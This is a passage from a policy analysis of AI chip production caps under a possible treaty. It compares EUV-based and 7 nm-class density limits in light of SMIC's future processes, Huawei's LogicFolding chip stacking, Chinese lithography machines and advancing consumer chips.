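Under a cap of zero, inspectors would not have to count AI chips, but they would still have to classify chips. According to the notes, some monitoring would remain, either to check that fabs make only non-AI chips or to confirm that they have shut down. If TSMC's 5 nm lines stayed open for phone and gaming chips, inspectors would have to tell an RTX 4090 from an H100 made on the same process. A mistake would matter more than under the other proposals, because no other control would apply to an accelerator misclassified as a gaming chip.

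If the cap were above zero, inspectors would also have to count output, and the unit they used would affect what foundries chose to make. If the treaty counted wafers or chips, foundries would use their quota for the most powerful accelerators they could produce, probably with EUV. A cap in H100-equivalents would remove that incentive, but the final figure depends on how the designer configures the die after it leaves the fab. Estimating transistor counts from die area and process density is less accurate than using TPP, but a foundry can do it before a wafer leaves the building.

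## How long a node or equipment line would hold

A production limit could work well when governments sign it and still fail a few years later. Foundries might learn to make strong accelerators on the permitted side of the line. Chinese companies have the strongest reason to improve what DUV can do, because they cannot buy EUV machines. So many ordinary chips might also move to the capped side that the limit would become impractical to keep, since phone and laptop makers move to denser processes every few years.

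### SMIC's next two processes

N+3 is SMIC's densest process so far. Ahmad and Wagner estimate how much further SMIC could shrink its chips without EUV in the successor processes, N+4 and N+5. Neither is in production.

| | N+3 (in production) | N+4 (estimate) | N+5 (estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Logic density (MTr/mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
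| Process of similar density | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 | Intel 18A, high-performance cells |

The densities follow from the first two rows because logic area is proportional to cell height times gate pitch. For N+4, the density is 113.4 × (228 × 57) ÷ (198 × 54) ≈ 137.8.

To get there, SMIC would have to make several changes at once:

- Remove one of the five wires that run between a cell's power lines. This shortens the cell but leaves less room to connect its transistors.
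- Halve the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell. Intel did this on Intel 4 and TSMC on N3, but both had EUV.
- Narrow wiring layer M2 from a 40 nm pitch to about 35 nm, so that the same number of wires fits over the shorter cell.
- Reduce the gate pitch to 54 nm, as Intel did at 10 nm without EUV.
- Narrow layer M1 from 38 to 36 nm to keep three wires for every two gates, or widen it to 54 nm and accept less flexible wiring.

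M2, at a 35 nm pitch, and M1, at 36 nm, would probably both need self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP). SMIC now uses SAQP for the fins and one wiring layer, so N+4 could need it for the fins and three wiring layers, each with its own cuts to align.

Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3, because a die works only if every layer works. If each quadruple-patterned layer spoiled 5% of dies, two such layers would leave 90% of them intact and four would leave 81%.

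N+5 would need a bigger change, with SMIC moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as TSMC plans to do with A16. SMIC could then widen some of its finest wires again, but it would have to thin the wafer, align new features with the transistors on the other side, expose their contacts and add metal to the back. Ahmad and Wagner expect this to cost much more than reaching a similar density with EUV, and see little point in shrinking further after N+5.

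Huawei's chip chief is more pessimistic about DUV, writing in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) that shrinking past 7 nm requires EUV. Her article promotes an alternative to shrinking, which gives her a reason to play down what DUV can still do. Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, will probably use N+4.

A 7 nm-class limit would cover all of these processes, and an EUV-based limit would cover none. A limit at the density of TSMC's N5, about 138 MTr/mm², would almost exactly match the estimated density of N+4, so SMIC could get under it by making its cells very slightly taller.

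### Stacking logic with LogicFolding

In May, Huawei (2026) announced an alternative called LogicFolding, which puts transistors on top of each other. The fab makes two wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring, and covers their faces with insulating oxide and copper pads. It then aligns the wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them slowly. The oxide surfaces bond, and the copper pads expand until they fuse.

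The connections have to be very close together, or signals would lose time travelling sideways to reach one. According to He, some of the most advanced commercial logic chips have connections about 10 micrometres apart. Huawei has reduced this to 1.5 micrometres, which fits about 44 times as many into the same area. Instead of crossing a block of the chip, a signal can drop a few micrometres to the other layer. He reports that wires on folded paths are 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths.

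Huawei achieved this spacing with 40 nm-generation tools, so a rule about EUV machines would not restrict the bonding step. Most bonding equipment is also outside current export controls, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026.

The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, is already on sale. Huawei launched it in a folding phone on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*) and then put it in the most expensive Mate 90 phones. It has two dies of about 121 mm² each, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

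Huawei has shipped a chip with memory under its logic, but has yet to show that it can stack two layers made up mostly of logic. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes a teardown that found most of a processor core's arithmetic circuits on the upper die and its caches directly below. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) likewise describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. The upper die is reportedly made on N+3 and the lower on N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

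### Density per footprint and density per layer

Huawei says that folding raised transistor density from 155 to 238 MTr/mm² in one generation. That would make the Kirin 9050 Pro denser than TSMC's N3P process, at 224, but the figures aren't comparable because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. Each layer averages only 119 MTr/mm², less than the previous, single-layer chip.

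Huawei's counting method also gives higher figures for flat chips. It gives 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030, while Ahmad and Wagner measured the process at 113. The table converts Huawei's roadmap to Ahmad and Wagner's scale. In the last column, the 2026 figure uses the same 113-to-155 ratio, and the later figures are Ahmad and Wagner's.

| | Huawei's figure, per footprint | On Ahmad and Wagner's scale |
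|---|---:|---:|
| 2025, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| 2026, two layers | 238 | About 174 |
| 2030 target | 292 | 215 |
| 2031 target | 400 | 295 |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* (2026) reports that Huawei bases its forecast of density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process on the 2031 target. Ahmad and Wagner think the jump from 2030 implies a third layer, some use of EUV, or much denser DUV processes. AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks an N2 die on an N3P die, would already reach 460 MTr per mm² of footprint in 2026.

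A treaty with a density threshold would have to specify whether transistors are counted per footprint or per layer. Counting per footprint would class the Kirin 9050 Pro as more advanced than a 3 nm chip. Counting per layer would classify its dies correctly but could miss stacks of older silicon. For example, two stacked layers at 50 MTr/mm² each would fall below a 7 nm-class limit, even though their combined density exceeds N7's.

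Folding puts more transistors in each chip but not on each wafer. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) notes that folding takes more wafers. A cap on 7 nm-class wafers would therefore remain effective against folding, because a foundry would use up its quota twice as fast, while a cap on finished chips would encourage folding.

### When stacking could reach accelerators

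Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in the Ascend 990 around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Until then, it will gain experience with the technique on phone chips, which are much easier to stack.

The main reason is yield. A fab that bonds whole wafers cannot discard the bad dies first, so a stack works only if both of its dies do. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work, in which case about half of two-die stacks would work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, and about 1% of two-die stacks. By the same calculation, about 12% of stacks of two 400 mm² dies, the size in the Ascend 950, would work, before any losses from bonding.

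Heat is another obstacle. He reports that the folded chip's AI circuits use 66% less power than the previous chip's for the same work. Part of that saving comes from using more silicon. Huawei replaced one large AI core and two small ones with four large cores, and ran them slowly at a lower voltage. At full speed, the new cores do 141% more work than the old ones but also produce more heat per square millimetre. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and rarely runs at full speed for long, whereas a data-centre accelerator draws hundreds of watts and its owner wants it busy all the time.

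Nvidia is expected to stack logic sooner, in its 2028 Feynman chips. Downing relays a report that Qualcomm will license Huawei's patents, so companies with denser processes may adopt the same technique. Stacking will probably improve the best accelerators at least as much as it improves Huawei's.

### Hua Hong's 7 nm-class line

Huawei helped set up Hua Hong's 7 nm-class production, and the Chinese chip designer Biren plans to use it, according to heise online, which cites Reuters. The site considers the expected output of several thousand wafers a month enough mainly for small-scale production.

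That would be a small supply for phones but a significant one for accelerators. Three thousand wafers a month is 36,000 a year, more than the 25,000 needed to meet Huawei's 2026 target. Hua Hong's yield will probably be worse at first, but even at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, 36,000 wafers would produce nearly 700,000 good dies of 400 mm². That would be enough for about 350,000 accelerators like the Ascend 950, if Hua Hong's customers could find the memory.

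A treaty that named the fabs it restricted would soon miss some of this output. A limit at the 7 nm class would apply to Hua Hong without rewording, although inspectors would have to visit another company. An EUV-based limit would not cover any of Hua Hong's line.

### Chinese immersion machines

SMIC and Hua Hong still depend on foreign lithography machines, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much they can produce. That dependence is starting to weaken. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) describes reports in July that a Chinese immersion machine had entered mass production.

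These machines are still unproven in advanced production. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a Financial Times report from September that SMIC and Huawei were still testing the leading Chinese model, from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. A manufacturer can start series production before customers trust its machines, so both reports may be right. An analyst quoted by Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, says the question now is whether China can make the machines reliably and get competitive yields from them.

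heise online describes Chinese lithography machines as suitable for processes down to 28 nm. Immersion machines for 28 nm and 7 nm use the same light, so Chinese toolmakers mostly have to improve alignment, speed and reliability. This is slow work, but Huawei is investing in the suppliers and helping to get their machines into fabs, where engineers can find the faults.

According to Stanciuc, the Yuliangsheng machine also has lenses from the German company Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. It is unclear how Yuliangsheng got them. If it cannot make equivalent lenses or buy them openly, it will struggle to build many machines, and a treaty could track lenses as well as complete machines.

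If China succeeded in building its own DUV machines, it could make more chips with DUV. This would not change which chips an EUV-based limit covered, because such a limit already permits DUV. It would make a 7 nm-class limit harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer estimate China's capacity from ASML's and Nikon's sales.

### China's EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It filled most of a factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

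There is no sign yet of a Chinese EUV production machine. Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said in late September 2026 that China's advanced chipmaking still relied on DUV and that manufacturers were working towards EUV, according to AsiaOne. Epoch AI thinks China's efforts to make advanced lithography machines are unlikely to succeed until after 2030.

Generating EUV light is an early step. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, 13 years before TSMC's N7+ process reached volume production. China could move faster, since its engineers know that the approach works and some of them helped build ASML's machines. But they would still need very precise mirrors, a brighter and more reliable light source, and a factory that could make more than one machine.

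An EUV-based limit could cover any machine that uses 13.5 nm light, including one made in China. But a Chinese machine would make the limit harder to check, because EUV machines would no longer all come from a single seller whose deliveries can be tracked. The limit would also miss a machine that printed equally fine patterns by some other method, so a treaty would do better to define the equipment by the pitch it can print in one exposure.

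### Ordinary chips on advanced nodes

Processes once used only in flagship phones are later used in cheap ones. In 2018, 7 nm-class chips were among the most advanced in the world. The MediaTek Helio G99, which Ahmad and Wagner took apart to compare with N+3, is a 7 nm-class chip for phones that cost about $100. TSMC makes it on N6, which has EUV layers, so a limit based on either 7 nm-class density or EUV would now restrict some of the cheapest smartphones on sale.

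The G99's die is 29 mm², so a wafer holds about 2,300. A hundred million phones using it would need roughly 43,000 wafers before allowing for defects. That is a small amount of silicon, but more than Huawei's 2026 accelerator target would take. A quota large enough for cheap phones could therefore also cover a great many accelerators, unless inspectors could tell phone wafers from accelerator wafers.

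Transistor-count thresholds also become outdated. Huawei's density figure implies that the Kirin 9050 Pro has about 29 billion transistors, just below the 30 billion at which the US foundry rule would presume it to be an accelerator.

Governments could raise the threshold as ordinary chips improve, but this would also exempt accelerators that were still just as useful. If a treaty's threshold rose from N7's density of 91 MTr/mm² to N5's 138, phones with N6 chips would become exempt, as would every Ascend 950.

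Better algorithms are a reason to move the threshold the other way. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold saving in compute each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 25,000 A100s today would need fewer than 1,000 in three years. It would therefore become more important to restrict older chips while consumers came to depend on them more. No single density threshold can address both changes, so negotiators would have to add another test, such as die size or memory, or accept that one of the two problems would keep growing.

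### How long Huawei would stay behind

There is also good evidence that an EUV-based limit could last. Seven years after the first commercial EUV chips, ASML still has no competitor in EUV machines. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. It also expects the Ascend 970 to be Huawei's first chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, four years after the B200 appeared.

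Epoch AI also expects Huawei's output to remain far behind Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make accelerators with the computing power of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 12 to 18% of the output that Epoch AI forecasts for Nvidia in 2028.

This forecast assumes that Nvidia keeps growing, which a production cap would prevent. If a treaty held EUV-based production at Nvidia's 2026 level of 23 million H100-equivalents, the optimistic forecast for Huawei's 2030 output would equal half to four-fifths of that amount, and 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now. None of Huawei's output would fall under the limit. A lead of three to four years should therefore reassure a government that wants to stay ahead of China much more than one that wants to restrict how much computing power exists.

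Huawei plans for the 970 to be four times as fast as the 950, but the move to N+4 would add only about 20% to transistor density. The rest of the improvement would have to come mainly from larger dies and more of them in each package, which require neither EUV nor a better node. TSMC could do the same with N7.

### Whether several years would be enough

A limit that worked until about 2030 could still be useful if governments wanted a temporary pause, perhaps to develop better ways of monitoring data centres. An EUV-based limit could take effect quickly and would immediately restrict the best accelerators. But it would start to weaken as soon as designers turned seriously to DUV, long before China had its own EUV machine. That might be acceptable for a pause of two or three years, because designing a new accelerator for N7 and finding the wafers, memory and power for millions of them would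 take much of that time.

A 7 nm-class limit would keep covering new accelerators for longer, including N+4, N+5, Hua Hong's line and folded Ascends. But the burden it imposed would grow each year, as cheaper and more ordinary products moved to the processes it restricted.

Inspectors would get some warning of technical changes, because Huawei tends to use new manufacturing methods in phones first, and anyone can buy a phone and cut its processor open. But the warning can be short. Phones with N+3 chips went on sale in November 2025, and the Ascend 950 entered mass production within a few months. For LogicFolding, the planned gap between phones and AI chips is about four years.

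Fixing an outdated limit would be harder than noticing that it was outdated. A country that made its accelerators with DUV would benefit from an EUV-based limit and have little reason to let others extend it. Negotiators would have more leverage before signing, when they could set dates for revising the threshold and decide what would happen if the parties failed to agree on a revision. If the limit then lapsed, a country that wanted out could refuse every revision and wait for the limit to expire. If the old threshold stayed in force, phone and laptop makers would bear more of the cost each year, so every government with an electronics industry would have a reason to keep negotiating.
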